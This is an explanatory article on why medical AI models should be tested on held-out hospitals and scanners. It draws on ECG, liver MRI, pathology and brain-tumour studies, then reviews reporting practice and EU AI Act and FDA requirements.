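|---|---|---|
| Average error (predicted minus actual) | +0.040 | −0.001 |
| Standard deviation of the errors | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| Root mean square error | 0.048 | 0.033 |

Random splits overestimated the AUC at a new hospital by about 0.04. Leaving sources out gave estimates with an average error of only −0.001, but they were more scattered. With only five test hospitals, that average is uncertain by about 0.015, so the study shows that the bias is small but not that it is zero.

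The gap was often larger for networks trained on a single source. One trained on data from Shandong Provincial Hospital had an AUC of 0.980 in cross-validation but 0.891 to 0.931 on the other four sources. But the network trained on the American data did better on the Shandong recordings (0.946) than in its own cross-validation (0.926), which can happen when a new hospital's cases are easier.

Labelling differences probably account for some of these gaps, but the experiment can't show how much. Shandong used a different coding system from the other sources, and two cardiologists helped translate it. Its abnormal recordings had no label for sinus rhythm (the heart's normal rhythm), so the team predicted one with a model fitted to the other four sources. For that label, the Shandong test partly measures agreement with the other sources' conventions.

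A smaller ECG study suggests labelling isn't the whole explanation. In *The Necessity of Multiple Data Sources for ECG-Based Machine Learning Models*, Plagwitz, Vogelsang and colleagues trained networks on one of three public collections and tested them on the other two, after matching the patients' age and sex as closely as they could. Balanced accuracy fell by 0.04 for two heart conditions and by 0.08 for recognising the patient's sex. Hospitals rarely record sex wrongly and don't apply different conventions to it, so most of that larger drop must come from the recordings or the patients.

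### A software fault that pooled testing hid

In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (November 2026), Pritha, Wang and Hu described how a pooled test had hidden a serious fault in their own software. They wanted to grade fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis, using 460 liver MRI examinations from three scanners. One of their models was a random forest that used measurements of the liver's shape and texture.

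On the Siemens Aera, the scanner with the fewest examinations, the forest detected cirrhosis with an AUC of 0.726 in pooled cross-validation. When the team trained it only on data from the other two scanners, its AUC on the Aera fell to 0.171. That is far below chance, so the rule it learned from those two scanners must have been reversed on the Aera.

The team traced the rule to a cropping error. In 115 examinations, the software had cropped the image to a region that missed the liver, and 189 measurements had defaulted to zero. On the other two scanners, 74 of the 93 affected patients had cirrhosis, so the forest could learn that zeros meant cirrhosis. None of the 22 affected patients on the Aera had cirrhosis. The problem didn't show up in pooled cross-validation because some of those 22 were always in the training data, where the forest could learn the exception.

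This was a fault in the input, so re-reading the labels wouldn't have found it. After the repair, the pooled AUC dropped from 0.726 to 0.568 and the held-out AUC rose from 0.171 to 0.519, so the fault had been inflating the pooled result. Pritha and colleagues then deliberately damaged the repaired data in 24 ways. The pooled C index (the chance that a model correctly orders two patients with different stages) never changed by more than 0.013, while the held-out C index fell by as much as 0.090.

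The choice of test also affected the comparison between models. When every scanner was in the training data, the forest's C index was 0.723 and a deep network's was 0.750, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On held-out scanners, the forest scored 0.561 and the network 0.646, a statistically significant difference. The evidence comes from one small dataset, and the team had used the Aera scanner to check their models during development, so it wasn't truly unseen.

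Pritha and colleagues repeated the comparison on 25,853 small images of lymph node tissue from 51 patients at four hospitals. Three pretrained networks supplied the image features. DINOv2 is a general image model, and the two versions of Phikon learned from pathology slides. These are the AUCs for detecting tumour:

| How the data were split | DINOv2 | Phikon | Phikon-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
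| By patient, with hospitals mixed | 0.849 | 0.990 | 0.985 |
| By hospital | 0.877 | 0.977 | 0.957 |

DINOv2's near-perfect score came from having images of the same patients in training and testing. Once the team separated the patients, separating the hospitals as well raised DINOv2's AUC by about 3 points and lowered the other two models' AUCs by 1 to 3 points. A developer who sees a large drop after holding out a hospital should therefore check whether the original split put images of the same patient in both training and testing.

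### Brain tumours at 32 institutions

The tumour-outlining competition run by Zenk and colleagues tested models on a much larger scale. The organisers sent 41 finished models to 32 institutions on six continents, which ran them on scans from 2,625 patients without releasing the images. Setting up the software took several weeks, and technical problems limited five institutions to running only some of the models.

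At most institutions, the top-ranked model had a median Dice overlap above 0.9, compared with about 0.83 for agreement between human readers. But scores were clearly lower at several institutions, and results were very poor for some individual cases, even at institutions that had supplied training data. Scores varied much more between institutions than between the leading models at a single institution. A hospital choosing among these models would learn more from testing one on its own patients than from the overall ranking.

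The organisers looked at some of the failures and found that models had marked bright areas caused by other diseases as swelling around the tumour, and had missed small patches of tumour separate from the main one. Such mistakes barely change an average over thousands of patients, but they could matter a great deal to the patient concerned.

Some of the reference outlines were wrong too. One organiser inspected 1,201 of them and found major errors in 125 (10.4 percent), including empty outlines, duplicate scans and 43 cases where an annotator had probably mistaken blood for active tumour. Excluding the faulty cases didn't significantly change the results. Zenk and colleagues suggest that the training data contain some of the same faults, so a model could score well by repeating them.

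The way many institutions produced their outlines may also have raised the models' scores. Experts corrected drafts from software trained on an earlier public collection, and the competing models had been trained on the same collection. If an expert left a mistake in a draft, a model that made the same mistake would have scored higher.

Comparing outlines with a good model's predictions helped locate the errors. The 240 cases where the two overlapped least, a fifth of the total, contained about 68 of the 125 major errors (54.4 percent). A random 240 cases would contain about 25.

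### What a clinical evaluation should report

A single average hides these problems, so an evaluation should give results for each hospital or device, with the number of ill patients behind each figure. Pritha and colleagues recommend publishing leave-one-scanner-out results alongside pooled ones. A pooled test on patients not used in training estimates how well a model will do at the hospitals that supplied its training data, while a test on a held-out source estimates how well it will do somewhere new.

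| What to report | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Results for each source, with confidence intervals | A good average that hides a weak hospital |
| The worst source, and the worst cases there | Failures that affect few patients |
| Calibration and the chosen cut-off at each source | Risks or decisions that don't carry over |
| How each source made its labels, and which findings it never recorded | Conventions or gaps that look like model errors |
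| Label sensitivity and specificity from a re-read random sample | A test that rewards copying a hospital's mistakes |

The result from the worst source needs a confidence interval because chance alone can make a model look bad at some hospital. Suppose a model catches 90 percent of ill patients at every hospital, and each of 32 hospitals tests it on 20 ill patients. There is about a 76 percent chance that at least one hospital will measure a sensitivity of 75 percent or less.

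The liver study shows why calibration and cut-offs need separate results. On new scanners, the deep network ranked patients better than chance. But with a cut-off of 0.5, its accuracy for cirrhosis was 61.8, 39.1 and 47.9 percent on the three scanners, the same as if it had called every patient free of cirrhosis. Cut-offs chosen with labels from each scanner raised accuracy to 64.3, 73.9 and 71.2 percent. Those figures are somewhat optimistic because the same patients were used to choose and test the cut-offs.

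The description of the labels should include who or what made them, how many readers saw each case, how the readers settled disagreements and whether they started from a computer's suggestion. If a hospital changed its labeling method partway through, evaluators should treat the two periods as separate sources.

### What regulators ask for

Article 10 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for "high-risk" AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. Developers must use suitable procedures to collect, label and clean the data, and must check the data for bias. The data must also reflect the geographical and practical setting where the system will be used. A developer who couldn't say how each hospital labelled its cases would struggle to show that they had met these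 requirements, but the article doesn't set a minimum label sensitivity or require a leave-one-source-out test.

As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The 2024 text puts AI medical devices that need an outside conformity assessment in the Annex I group. Manufacturers should check the amended annex, since any change to the list could affect which duties apply to them directly.

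The dates were postponed by the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to which the EU Council gave final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the matching parts of the law, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments mostly provided more time and left the Act's heavy demands in place.

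The most relevant US document is a draft that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published on 7 January 2025. PolicyRisk's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) summarises the draft's advice on what companies should submit when they seek permission to sell an AI device, including how they established the reference standard and who annotated the data. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* adds that the FDA expects developers to test performance across representative populations, address bias early and keep monitoring a device after its release.

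The FDA's advice isn't binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency as saying that its guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities. The FDA also doesn't seem to have finalized the draft. It put the final version on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026, and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI guidance was again among the priorities for fiscal 2027.

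Separate FDA guidance from August 2025 covers plans that set out in advance how a company will change an AI device and assess each change. A company that expects to correct its labels after a device is on sale could use such a plan to describe how it would retrain the model on re-read labels and which hospitals it would use to test the new version.
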